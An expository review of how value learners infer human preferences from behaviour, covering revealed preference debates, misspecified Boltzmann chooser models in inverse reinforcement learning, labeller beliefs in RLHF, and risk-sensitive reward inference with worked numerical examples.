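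They also argue that behaviour doesn't contain all of this detail, because people disagree about what counts as irrational. Americans and Indians have explained the same actions differently, and some people changed their minds about which choice between gambles was rational after hearing an argument for one side. Specifying one reasonable account of a person therefore takes information beyond their behaviour. But a learner may not need to single out one account if all the reasonable ones recommend the same action.

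### Simplicity, extra evidence and modest assumptions

The theorem measures simplicity by program length, which depends on the programming language. One objection is that someone could invent a language in which the true planner and reward have the shortest possible description. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such a language would be unreasonable, and they limit their result to languages that can express the steps of the proof in short programs. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

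A difference in complexity that counts as "slight" in the proof can also be a large difference in probability. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit in a program halves its starting probability, so an explanation that needs 20 more bits starts out about a million times less likely. If the true pair were 20 bits shorter than its rivals, the rule would strongly favour it. The theorem doesn't exclude this, although it is impossible if the true pair is as complex as Armstrong and Mindermann suspect.

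Other measures of simplicity do no better. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the explanation that the patient follows a fixed habit is as simple as before, because following a habit takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Looking for the simplest reward function favours a patient who wants nothing, while looking for the simplest planner favours one who wants only to do what they do. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would still allow mixtures of them, with one explanation for some situations and another for the rest. It would also allow the true pair with both signs reversed, since reversing the signs hardly changes the complexity of either part.

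Another response is to look for evidence beyond choices, such as how the person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, with a very strong hand. Her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he holds one particular pair of cards, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they compare hands and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have guessed from his confidence that he will. Alice would call in either case, even though her desires and beliefs in one are the opposite of those in the other.

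Someone who could read Alice's thoughts as a computer program could tell whether she wants to win or lose. One version of the program estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. But the reader would have to know which part of the program represents her chance of winning. Nothing in a human brain is labelled, so interpreting it requires assumptions. Asking Alice what she wants also requires assumptions, because her answer is another piece of behaviour, and believing it means assuming that she knows her aims and reports them honestly.

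People make such assumptions all the time, and often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. They suggest that a learner could start from a small set of these and infer the rest from data. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the patient who always picks the worst option.

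Modest assumptions like this exclude the absurd cases, but they are not enough to decide between the explanations of the students' prices. A student who takes more pleasure in winning on a familiar subject and a student who gives familiar events more weight are both pursuing understandable goals fairly well. To tell them apart, a learner needs a more specific assumption, and it could infer the wrong values if that assumption is wrong.

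### The debate over revealed preference

Economists have argued for decades about whether choices can define preferences. Under strict revealed preference theory, preferring one option to another means choosing it, or being disposed to choose it, when both are available. The philosopher Daniel Hausman objects that choices also depend on beliefs. A patient who would rather have treatment A may choose B because they wrongly think their hospital doesn't offer A. To infer either the preference or the belief from the choice, an observer must know the other.

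Hausman also argues that economists need to consider preferences about things nobody gets to choose. Knowing who someone wants to win helps predict how they will vote, but no single voter chooses the winner. For Hausman, a preference is a person's ranking of the alternatives based on everything they consider relevant, and it produces a choice only when combined with beliefs.

Many combinations of beliefs and preferences can fit the same choices. For example, a student who leaves school early may dislike studying or may expect little benefit from a degree. The economist Charles Manski therefore urged other economists to ask people directly what probabilities they give to future events.

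Amartya Sen criticized a different inference, from what people choose to what is good for them. In 1977 he argued that economists use "preference" both for what a person chooses and for what makes that person better off. These can differ when people act on a commitment, such as a duty to others. For example, a patient might choose a treatment that is worse for them because it would be easier on their family. Hausman thinks Sen was wrong to find two concepts of preference in economics, but agrees that people can prefer things that do not benefit them.

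Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (2007), argue that choices can't reveal what is good for a person even if the person is perfectly rational and economists observe every choice. Their extreme example is someone who always chooses cake over a painful death, but would be happiest if death were the only option. Offering that person a choice can't reveal this, because death is then no longer the only option. Nobody believes such a person exists, but Kőszegi and Rabin argue that economists rule out the possibility by common sense, not by observing choices.

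They also give more realistic examples. Someone who always shares when they can may enjoy giving, or they may share only to avoid feeling guilty and would be happier if they never had to choose. Similarly, if embarrassment lowered the students' prices for bets on unfamiliar facts, some of them might have preferred not to be offered those bets, and no price they named could show this.

*The Case for Mindless Economics*, an essay by the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is the best-known defence of economics based only on choices. They argue that economic theories make claims about choices, not about what happens in people's minds, so evidence from psychology or brain science can't refute them. A commentary by Econlib (2006), an economics website, finds part of this sensible, since a study of cats can't disprove a theorem about prime numbers, but objects that Gul and Pesendorfer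 come close to making economics a separate subject by definition.

*How mindless is standard economics really?* replies that standard economics already relies on evidence other than choices, because its theories have content that no procedure for observing choices could reveal. Savage's assumption about the value of prizes is arguably an example, since the voter's bets were the same whether or not it was true.

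Philosophers have since defended revealed preference in more moderate forms. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) accepts that economists must take people's beliefs into account when describing their options. The patient who thinks A is unavailable is then choosing only among the remaining treatments, so their choice of B doesn't reveal a preference for B over A. On this view, preferences can still be patterns of choice. Hausman replies that economists can then no longer tell from behavior alone which options someone is choosing between, and that finding out what people believe requires assumptions about what they want.

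Another objection is that if a preference is just a pattern of choices, it can't explain those choices. In *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, Vredenburgh (2020) replies that this objection assumes the wrong view of explanation. She argues that a theory can explain choices by showing that many of them fit the same pattern, without identifying their causes.

These defences may be adequate for an economist who wants to predict choices. The economist can treat bets on familiar and unfamiliar facts as different options, and record that students prefer the familiar ones. Whether pride or decision weights explain the preference matters to the economist only when predicting a new kind of choice. But someone who wants to act in the students' interests needs to know why they have the preference, and that question cannot be expressed in a theory that defines preferences as choices.

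Kőszegi and Rabin think economists can answer some questions of this kind by adding plausible assumptions. Suppose someone sees a fair coin land heads three times, and then prefers a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails to one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. After three tails, they make the opposite choice. If they value money equally whichever way the coin lands, they must wrongly believe that a run of one result makes the other more likely (the gambler's fallacy).

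Knowing about this mistake helps us infer what else the person wants. After three heads, they might be offered a choice between two bets on the next flip. The first pays four apples for heads and four oranges for tails, and the second pays five oranges for heads and five apples for tails. If they choose the first, they are giving up a piece of fruit to get oranges in the case they think more likely, so they probably prefer oranges to apples. An economist who assumed that the person just likes betting on tails after a run of heads could not tell from this choice which fruit they prefer.

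The method must start from a situation where it is obvious what people want, such as a bet on coin flips. Kőszegi and Rabin call a taste for betting on changes in coin flips "wacky", and few would disagree. But Heath and Tversky think their students had a taste for being right about subjects they knew well, which isn't wacky. To infer those students' beliefs from their bets, an economist would have to assume that $15 is worth the same to them however they win it, which is the point in dispute.

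## What a value learner gets wrong when its model of the chooser is wrong

The Boltzmann model treats anything odd in a person's choices as random noise. But noise can't explain a consistent preference for one of two options that the model rates as equal, such as the patients' preference for treatment A.

The same problem arises with Heath and Tversky's students. Those who weren't playing for cash bet on their own answers over the matched lotteries 22% of the time when their confidence was low and 69% of the time when it was high. A model in which only the prize and the odds matter predicts an even split in both cases, whatever β is.

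To reproduce a share q, the learner has to add ln(q/(1 − q))/β to the utility of betting on one's own answer. The last column uses β = 5 and a prize value of 1.

| Confidence in the answer | Students who bet on it | Utility the learner must add | At β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% to 50% | 22% | −1.27/β | −0.25 |
| Between 50% and 75% | 43% | −0.28/β | −0.06 |
| 75% to 100% | 69% | +0.80/β | +0.16 |

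For the students who played for cash, the same calculation gives −0.90/β at low confidence and +0.20/β at high confidence.

More data makes the learner more confident in its wrong conclusion, because a consistent bias doesn't average out over many choices the way random mistakes do. Suppose the learner compares the hypothesis that the confident students have no preference with the hypothesis that betting on their own answer is worth an extra 0.80/β to them. If 69% of the choices favour their own answers, the evidence supports the second hypothesis by about 2 to 1 after 10 choices and by about 1,600 to 1 after 100.

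A designer could make utility depend on money alone, leaving the learner only β to adjust. On high-confidence questions, students still chose their own answers 70% of the time when the lottery had a 6% higher chance of winning. If that means six percentage points and the prize is worth 1, the formula fits only when β is about −14, which would mean that students prefer the option with the lower expected payoff. Since β can't be negative, the best fit is 0, and the learner wrongly infers that the students choose at random.

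### An assistant that bets for the person

Suppose an assistant has learned the utilities in the table and places bets for a student. It can back the student's football forecast, which has an 80% chance of being right, or enter a lottery with a 95% chance of the same prize. It values the forecast at 0.80 + 0.16 = 0.96 and the lottery at 0.95, so it backs the forecast. On a subject where the student is only 40% confident, it values the student's answer at 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15, so it prefers a lottery with a 20% chance. With a $20 prize, the student would win about $300 less over 100 bets of the first kind than with the better option, and about $400 less over 100 of the second.

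These sums are losses only if the student wants only the money. If Heath and Tversky are right that people also bet to get credit for being correct, the extra 0.16 could reflect a real pleasure. But the student may feel little pride in a bet that the learner chose and placed, so the learner could be wrong to apply the bonus to those bets even if it is accurate for the student's own.

The student's overconfidence would add a separate loss, as it did in the experiment on football and politics. An assistant that treated the student's stated probabilities as accurate would overrate the forecasts even before it added any bonus.

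The learner also has to attach the invented utility to some feature of the options. If it describes bets by topic, it may conclude that the student loves football and dislikes politics, and start recommending football in settings that have nothing to do with betting. If it describes them as skill or chance, it may conclude that the student likes tests of skill. Both descriptions fit the old choices, but they predict different choices once the student takes a course in politics. An assistant that learned a dislike of politics will keep avoiding political bets the student would now be happy to make.

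### How wrong a model can be before the answer is wrong

These examples concern one effect and one formula, but Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked more generally how far a person can depart from a learner's model before the learner infers the wrong reward function. In their framework, the learner assumes that a behavioural model f turns rewards into behaviour, while the person follows a model g. The learner's model is misspecified if f and g differ. The learner sees the behaviour g(R) that the true reward R produces, and infers a reward that would produce the same behaviour under f. The learner has unlimited data, so any remaining error comes from the model.

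They first counted an inferred reward as good enough if it met one of two standards. The looser standard requires it to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stricter one requires it to rank every policy in the same order as the true reward. The table shows which errors the usual models can tolerate.

| Assumed model | Same best policies despite | Same ranking of all policies despite |
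|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | No error at all | Never guaranteed, even with a correct model |
| Boltzmann | Any behaviour in which every action has some chance and the best actions are the most common | A wrong β, and nothing else |
| Reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus, and nothing else |

The Boltzmann model is therefore much more forgiving than the assumption of perfect choice. A wrong β scales all the inferred utilities by the same factor, which is harmless unless the value of something is fixed in advance, as the prize was in the betting assistant example. But the students' choices don't meet even this looser standard. Two equally good options both count as best, so a person must choose them equally often, and the students didn't. When the lottery was slightly better, they mostly chose the worse option.

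This objection no longer applies if the students' true reward function includes pride in being right. The students may then be ordinary Boltzmann choosers whose rewards include more than money. So whether the model is misspecified depends on what the students value, which is what the learner is trying to infer.

A standard that calls two reward functions either equivalent or different can't separate small mistakes from large ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, therefore measured the distance between them. Their measure ignores differences that can't affect the ranking of policies, rescales both reward functions to the same size and compares what is left. A distance of 0 means that the two rank all policies identically, and a distance of 1 means that they point in opposite directions. The model f is ε-robust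 to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

1. Whenever a reward explains the person's behaviour under f, it lies within ε of the true reward that produced the behaviour under g.
2. The same guarantee holds when the person really does follow f.
3. The person never behaves in a way that f rules out.
4. The two models differ for at least some rewards.

For the Boltzmann model, they prove that this holds exactly when the person behaves as the model would predict for someone whose reward differs from that person's by at most ε. The confident students behave like Boltzmann choosers who get an extra utility of 0.80/β from betting on their own answers. The learner's error is harmless if that extra utility is small compared with everything else the students care about, and serious if the extra utility changes which options rank highest.

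### Small errors with large effects

A nearly correct model does not guarantee a nearly correct reward. In 2023 Skalse and Abate presumed that slightly wrong assumptions about the environment would give a similar ranking of policies, but their later paper proves that they may not.

The first result is that no continuous model can guarantee an error below the maximum of 1, however small the difference between the person's actual behaviour and the model's prediction. A model is continuous if a slight change in reward changes the behaviour it predicts only slightly, as in the Boltzmann model.

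A patient who is almost indifferent between two treatments, A and B, shows how this can happen. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, choosing A 51% of the time means that A is worth 0.04 more than B, and choosing it 49% of the time means that B is worth 0.04 more. Slight unease about unknown odds could shift the patient's choices from one rate to the other. The two reward functions rank the treatments in opposite orders, so the distance between them is 1.

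This makes the theorem sound worse than it is for the patient, who loses very little by getting the slightly worse of two nearly equal treatments. The measure doesn't reflect how small the loss is because it rescales every reward function to the same size. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that the measure is demanding and that others may allow weaker guarantees. But the error could still do harm if a system later treats the patient's weak preference as a strong one.

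The second result is closer to the experiments on ambiguity. A learner has to assume how likely each action is to lead to each outcome. If it gets these probabilities even slightly wrong, it can't guarantee a distance below 0.5, which the paper describes as very large. In a bet with two outcomes, a person who gives a 50% chance of winning a decision weight of 0.40 acts as if the chance were 40%. A learner that uses the true odds therefore has different probabilities from the ones the person acts on, which is the mistake the theorem describes.

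A small error in a learner's model of how a person weights outcomes can reverse the ranking of two options when large gains and losses nearly cancel. Suppose a bet has an even chance of a gain worth 51 and a loss worth 49, so its expected value is 1. A slightly pessimistic person gives the gain a weight of 0.49 and the loss 0.51, and values the bet at 0.49 × 51 − 0.51 × 49 = 0. They therefore prefer a sure gain of 0.5. A learner that assumes a weight of 0.5 can explain this choice by lowering the value of the gain from 51 to 49. It then ranks the sure gain above the bet, even though the bet is worth twice as much at the true odds.

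The same holds for the discount rate, which sets how much less a reward counts when it comes later. Estimates of people's discount rates vary widely, and a learner has a guarantee only if the rate it uses matches the person's exactly. Some restrictions on the possible reward functions would remove these counterexamples, provided the true reward satisfied the restriction.

Even with a correct model of the chooser, an assistant may act wrongly in new situations. Skalse and Abate show that none of the standard models can guarantee that an inferred reward will still lead to the best policies after the odds or the discount rate change. A learner may therefore correctly rank all the bets it has seen but misrank new ones.

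### When the error stays in proportion

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) also found that a small bias can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred reward if someone designs the bias to do so. But they identified conditions under which the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of people, so a more accurate model lowers the limit on that error.

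One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best. The other is strong log-concavity, which roughly means that the fit worsens quickly as the learner moves away from that reward in any direction. A bias in the person's behaviour then shifts the best-fitting reward only a little. When the fit is nearly as good over a wide range of rewards, a slight bias can shift it a long way.

Under the Boltzmann formula, the inferred difference in utility is much more sensitive to small changes in a patient's choices when they almost always pick the same treatment. With β = 1, a change from 50% to 51% in how often they pick the familiar treatment changes the inferred difference by 0.04, while a change from 98% to 99% changes it by 0.70. The choices of someone who almost always picks the familiar treatment are therefore poor evidence of how much more they value it, and a small bias in those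 choices distorts the estimate far more.

This seems to contradict the example of the almost indifferent patient, where the error was greatest near 50%, because the two papers measure error differently. Hong and colleagues use the ordinary distance between two lists of numbers, on which +0.04 and −0.04 are close together. Skalse and Abate object that two reward functions can be very close on this measure and lead to opposite actions, or very far apart and lead to the same ones. An assistant only has to get the sign right to choose between the two treatments, but it also has to get the size right to judge whether the better one is worth its price.

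Skalse and Abate also argue that real problems usually have many best-fitting rewards, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds. These are fair objections to relying on the guarantee, but they don't show that errors are usually large, because a proof that no guarantee exists concerns the worst case.

Simulations give some idea of how much ordinary errors in the learner's model matter. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with various biases in randomly generated environments and in a driving task. When the learner knew which bias a person had, the bias sometimes made the reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10 made inference worse by much more than any difference between the biases.

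One of the simulated people looks only a few steps ahead. On a grid with two rewards, this person heads for the bottom one because the top one is too far away to notice. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the person has considered both, so it infers that the bottom reward can't be much smaller than the top one. A person who bets on football because politics makes them feel ignorant could mislead a learner in the same way, but the simulations don't include that bias, so they don't show how large the resulting error would be.

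A learner also can't assume that it knows which options the person was choosing between. Skalse and Abate cite Freedman, Shah and Dragan, who found that mistakes about the available options are sometimes catastrophic for inference. The patient who wrongly thinks their hospital doesn't offer treatment A would be such a case.

### Labellers' beliefs about the AI's competence

A person who labels an AI system's behaviour may also consider whether the system could repeat it successfully. A clip of a car overtaking neatly looks good to someone who trusts the car, and reckless to someone who expects it to swerve next time. The difference lies in what the labellers believe about the AI's competence, rather than how competent they feel themselves. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies how such beliefs affect labels and what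 happens to a system trained on those labels.

Standard RLHF assumes that labellers compare the rewards in the two clips. A more recent alternative assumes that they compare the quality of the decisions, judged as if the agent would act perfectly from then on. In Dandekar and colleagues' belief-based preference model, labellers judge those decisions by how they expect the agent to act. The model gives each clip the score

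B = Σ γᵗ A(sₜ, aₜ),

where A(sₜ, aₜ), the advantage, is how much better it is to take action aₜ in situation sₜ than to do what the labeller expects the agent to do on average. The labeller works this out on the assumption that the agent will then carry on as they expect. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives later steps less weight. The chance of preferring clip 1 to clip 2 is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(B₁ − B₂))),

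where α plays the same part as β in the Boltzmann formula.

Suppose a self-driving car can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland. The cliff road is better if the car drives perfectly. If a labeller prefers the cliff road because they overrate the car's driving, training may teach a car that drives badly to take it. If the labeller underrates a car that drives well, training will teach it to waste time on the inland road.

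The ideal belief for labellers to hold about the agent is the one that makes their labels produce the best policy training can reach with the given clips. If labels are unlimited and noiseless and the agent can learn any policy, labellers should judge as if the agent will act perfectly. If the agent can't learn every policy, they may need to allow for its mistakes.

Dandekar and colleagues prove a bound on the cost of a wrong belief. If the labeller misjudges the value of one action in one situation by δ, the trained agent's expected total reward falls short of the best reachable by at most

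δ / (1 − γ).

The labels change what the agent does only if δ is larger than the gap between that action and the best one. The agent then loses at most δ each time it meets the situation. Even if it meets the situation at every step, its total discounted loss is at most δ(1 + γ + γ² + …) = δ/(1 − γ), which is 20 when δ = 2 and γ = 0.9. The loss will be much smaller if the situation is rare.

The proof assumes that labellers compare single steps without random mistakes, that the agent learns a separate response for each situation, and that its final policy respects every label. When there are several wrong beliefs, the paper replaces δ with the size of the largest error. That is safe when the beliefs concern different situations, but two errors in the same situation can add up. If a labeller overrates one action by 0.5 and underrates a better alternative by 0.5, the two errors can reverse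 a true gap of 0.8, and the agent then loses more than either error alone would allow.

Large neural networks don't learn a separate response for each situation, so a mistaken label about overtaking could also change how a car behaves at junctions, an effect the bound doesn't cover.

Dandekar and colleagues simulated a limited agent on a seven-by-seven grid with a goal worth +200 and two cliff squares worth −200 each. The agent made a fixed share of its moves at random. Simulated labellers compared its routes, assuming a share of random moves that could differ from the true one. The table gives the average return after training.

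| Random moves the labeller assumed | None in fact | 10% in fact | 30% in fact | 50% in fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the accurate belief did best. The exception is the agent that made 10% of its moves at random, which scored 3.11 with labels that assumed a perfect agent and 1.47 with accurate labels. At 30% random moves, accurate labels had only a small advantage, and their margin of error slightly overlaps with that of labels that assumed a perfect agent. A bigger mistake also doesn't always lower the score more, since a perfect agent did better with labellers who assumed 50% random moves than with those who assumed 30%.

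### The driving study

The grid shows what such beliefs would do if labellers acted on them. To test whether real people do, Dandekar and colleagues randomly assigned 259 participants to three groups. One group first watched a video of a simulated car obeying traffic laws and overtaking successfully. Another watched the car drift across lanes and crash, and the third saw neither video.

Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, shown side by side. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake. They were told in the instructions that their answers would help improve the car.

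After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the researchers removed eight at random to leave 46 in each group. They averaged each person's answers, using only those given with extreme confidence. People who had seen the crash preferred the cautious clips more strongly than people who had seen the good driving did (p = .015). The effect was small. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video (p = .229 and .847).

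The result supports the idea that beliefs about an AI's competence can affect labels, but the support is weaker because the analysis dropped less confident answers. Dandekar and colleagues argue that on online platforms such answers often come from people who are rushing or not paying attention. But some may come from attentive people who were unsure, and the videos may have changed which clips people felt sure about. The groups could then differ partly because their remaining answers were about different pairs of clips.

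The crash video may also have made people more cautious about driving in general. To check this, the researchers asked participants which skills the car still needed, then had GPT-4 rate how safe the car sounded in each reply. Ratings were lower after the crash video, so the videos probably changed beliefs about this car. But a general unease, rather than those beliefs, could still have changed the preferences.

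Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling labellers about an agent's known limits, or showing them typical examples of its current behaviour as training goes on. The examples must be representative, because a company could use the same method to steer labels by hiding failures.

People can also be wrong about what they have just seen. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) proposes that a learner should treat a person's feedback as being about the behaviour the person believes took place. If an evaluator praises a robot hand for grasping a ball when the hand is only in front of the ball, the praise should count in favour of grasping. The proposal is theoretical, and applying it requires knowing what the evaluator believed.

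### Judging answers one can't check

A different difficulty is that people who label language models' answers often don't know enough about the subject to tell which answer is right. Whether this matters depends on what developers think the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes labels that extend the developers' own judgement, labels that count because the labellers have some authority to decide, and labels that are evidence about an independent fact. Labellers need expertise if their labels are evidence about a drug's side effects, but not if they have the authority to decide and are saying which tone they like.

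Finding people with that expertise is hard. *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test of systems that score answers about images, offered experts $250 an hour to compare college-level answers in 30 subjects and still found it difficult to get them to agree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a preference for fluent wrong answers among the common errors in preference data and suggests fact-checking and expert labels as remedies.

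The competence effect would appear if a labeller thought two answers equally likely to be correct but favoured the one they felt better able to judge. For example, a labeller who knows about diet but not about drugs might give a diet plan and a prescription each a 70% chance of being sound, yet reliably pick the diet plan. Preferring a fluent wrong answer is different, because the labeller may believe it is correct.

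A reward model could not separate this from a real advantage of diet plans. If labellers chose the diet plan 69% of the time, the reward model would score it 0.80 higher than the alternative. Training can then enlarge the preference. In the standard objective that Liu and colleagues describe, a weight τ sets the penalty for departing from the language model's earlier behaviour. If the model initially gave both kinds of answer equally often, the best policy under that objective would give the diet plan 69% of the time at τ = 1, 83% at τ = 0.5 and 98% at τ = 0.2.

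There is stronger evidence that labels contain systematic errors of some kind. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, found that labellers' inconsistency leaned in particular directions in two RLHF datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent labellers changed the majority's verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts, and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. They argue that people often make up an answer on the spot when they have no settled opinion. Their results don't show how competent the labellers felt or whether that feeling changed their answers.

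The claim that labellers prefer answers in areas where they feel competent is therefore an untested inference from betting experiments. It also assumes that labelling resembles betting, which may not be true. Labellers win no prize when an answer turns out to be correct. They may still fear blame, especially if the company compares their labels with other people's, and this could make them choose whichever answer is easier to defend.

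### Does showing two answers together make it worse?

If Fox and Tversky's comparative ignorance hypothesis applies to labelling, a labeller who can check only one of two answers might rate the other lower when the two appear together than when it appears alone.

There are reasons to expect a weaker effect than in the laboratory. Both answers usually respond to the same question, so the labeller often knows equally little about each. Experiments have also given conflicting results on how much comparison matters. Trautmann and colleagues found that part of the effect arose because people priced two bets side by side and used the clear bet as a reference point. This distortion didn't arise when people only chose between the bets.

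This suggests that the form of the question may matter more than the presence of two answers. Asking which answer is better resembles a choice between bets, while asking for a score for each answer with both on screen resembles joint pricing. A labeller giving scores might therefore use the checkable answer as the standard and mark the other down for every way it could turn out worse. Developers who collect such scores might record a stronger dislike of unfamiliar answers than the labellers' choices would show.

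The driving study can't show whether comparison contributes to the bias, because every participant saw the clips in pairs. A direct test would use answers that experts had already checked, with familiar and unfamiliar ones matched for accuracy. Some labellers would score the answers one at a time, some would score them in pairs, and some would only pick the better of two. The experimenters would also ask labellers how likely each answer was to be correct, since they might simply think the unfamiliar ones less accurate. If labellers marked down unfamiliar answers that they thought just as likely to be correct, and did so more when scoring pairs than when scoring one at a time, comparison would be part of the cause. If they did so equally in both conditions, the bias would come from their lack of knowledge, and changing how the answers are displayed would not remove it.

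## Models that include the chooser's attitudes to uncertainty

If a learner's model of a patient omits ambiguity aversion, the learner may conclude that the patient dislikes new treatments. A more accurate model could prevent this mistake. Skalse and Abate doubt that any model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of misspecification, but even a partial correction could help if it removes the largest error. Researchers have added false beliefs, pessimism and differences in reliability to the Boltzmann model, and also tried to learn people's biases from data.

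### Inferring beliefs and biases together with preferences

Someone who smokes every day may wish they could stop. A learner that treats all mistakes as random noise will conclude that this person wants to smoke, because they do it so consistently. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, argue that a learner should instead infer a person's preferences, beliefs and biases together. Their model of a person has five unknown parts:

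- U, the utility of each outcome.
- p, the person's beliefs about the world.
- k, how steeply they discount later rewards.
- Y, whether they discount at all and, if so, whether they foresee their own temptations.
- α, how reliably they choose, like β in the Boltzmann formula.

A reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, and this discounting can make a person abandon a plan. For example, a person with k = 1 is three steps from a doughnut worth 6 and four steps from a healthy meal worth 10. The doughnut counts for 1.5 and the meal for 2, so the person sets out for the meal. When they reach the doughnut shop, the meal is still one step away and counts for 5, but the doughnut now counts for 6, so they stop for the doughnut.

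The learner applies Bayes' rule to every combination of the five parts:

P(U, p, Y, k, α given the actions) ∝ P(actions given U, p, Y, k, α) × P(U, p, Y, k, α).

Evans and colleagues divided each continuous quantity into a grid of values and evaluated every combination. They could do this because their problems used small maps with a few restaurants.

On one map, a person takes a long route past a closed noodle shop and ends up at a vegetarian café. They may have been avoiding a doughnut shop on the shorter route, or they may have wanted noodles without knowing that the shop was closed. The learner infers the person's beliefs and preferences together, so the route suggests that they probably like noodles if they believed the noodle shop was open, but is no evidence about noodles if they knew it was closed.

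The same approach would stop a learner from deciding too early why a patient refuses treatment B. Let recovery be worth 1, let b be the patient's probability that B works, and let c be how much they mind the scar. Treatment A is worth 0.6 and B is worth b − c, so the choice depends only on b − c. A patient with b = 0.6 and c = 0.1 therefore chooses the same way as one with b = 0.5 and c = 0. The learner would keep both explanations until it saw a choice that distinguished them, such as one made after a large trial had established B's success rate.

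Evans and colleagues had no record of what their imaginary diners wanted, so they compared the model's inferences with those of human judges. Fifty people saw someone visit a doughnut chain twice and the vegetarian café once. The model gave a 59% probability that this person preferred the café, and 54% of the judges thought so. A model that ignores temptation infers a preference for doughnuts, since the person chose them more often. But the judges' figure has a margin of error of seven percentage points, so it is compatible with an even split. In another experiment, 71 people wrote their own explanations of a route. They and the model favoured the same three kinds of explanation, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation. This agreement shows that the model's inferences are somewhat like people's, but people can be wrong about each other, and Evans and colleagues themselves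 want a better standard.

The model still assumes that people act on coherent probabilities, so no false belief can make it expect Ellsberg's pattern. Let R be the person's probability of drawing red from the unknown box, and let winning be worth 1. The model gives these chances of picking the known box:

- For a bet on red, 1 / (1 + exp(−α(0.5 − R))).
- For a bet on green, 1 / (1 + exp(−α(R − 0.5))).

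The two chances always add up to 1, so the chance of picking the known box both times is at most 25%, whatever R and α are. But many people reliably pick the known box both times. A learner given only their bets on red would wrongly infer that they expected few red balls.

Later papers examine when inferences of this kind can succeed. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), Skalse and Abate study how much about a person's reward remains undetermined when the learner's model includes non-exponential discounting. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues consider a person who chooses badly at first and improves with experience. They prove guarantees for some ways of inferring that person's reward and show that in other cases no guarantee is possible. *Dynamic Discrete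 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares IRL with the models economists use for decisions made over time. It cites a 2022 proof that observing someone in sufficiently different environments can yield a reward that works in new ones, even if the observations do not identify the true reward.

### Judging each option by its worst case

Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, build ambiguity aversion into the model directly. They work with costs instead of utilities, and assume that a person picks the action with the lowest value of

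ρ(Z) = max E_q[Z], taken over every q in a set 𝒫.

Z is the uncertain cost of the action, q is one possible set of probabilities for the outcomes, and E_q[Z] is the average cost under those probabilities. The set 𝒫 is the person's risk envelope. If it contains only the true probabilities, the person minimises average cost, but if it contains every possible set of probabilities, they consider only the worst outcome. This is the maxmin model from Ellsberg's boxes, written in terms of costs.

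An existing theorem shows that the formula covers every way of judging risk that satisfies four conditions:

1. An action that costs at least as much in every outcome is at least as risky.
2. Adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the risk by that amount.
3. Doubling every cost doubles the risk.
4. The risk of two uncertain costs together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

Singh and colleagues therefore don't have to guess a formula for each person's attitude. They only have to find the envelope. When they know the costs and observe single decisions, they proceed as follows:

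1. Start with an envelope that contains every possible set of probabilities.
2. Observe an action, and consider the probabilities under which it would have been the best choice.
3. Find the highest average cost that the action could have under any of those probabilities.
4. Remove from the envelope all probabilities that would give the action a higher average cost than that.
5. Repeat with the next action.

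In a simulation with three possible outcomes, the estimated envelope came close to the true one after about 20 decisions. Singh and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited data and suitably smooth costs, the learner predicts the person's actions exactly.

Because the estimate starts with every possibility and shrinks as data rule some out, a learner with little data will overestimate a person's pessimism. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that one participant's inferred envelope in an earlier driving experiment covered almost every possibility. They propose having a robot steer the person into situations where the response is likely to rule out more of the envelope, which made learning faster in their experiments. They also explain Ellsberg's choices with an envelope that covers every possible mixture of balls.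 This assumption is much stronger than necessary. It would make a bet on the unknown box worthless, but Fox and Tversky's students offered $14.85 for one even with the clear bag beside it.

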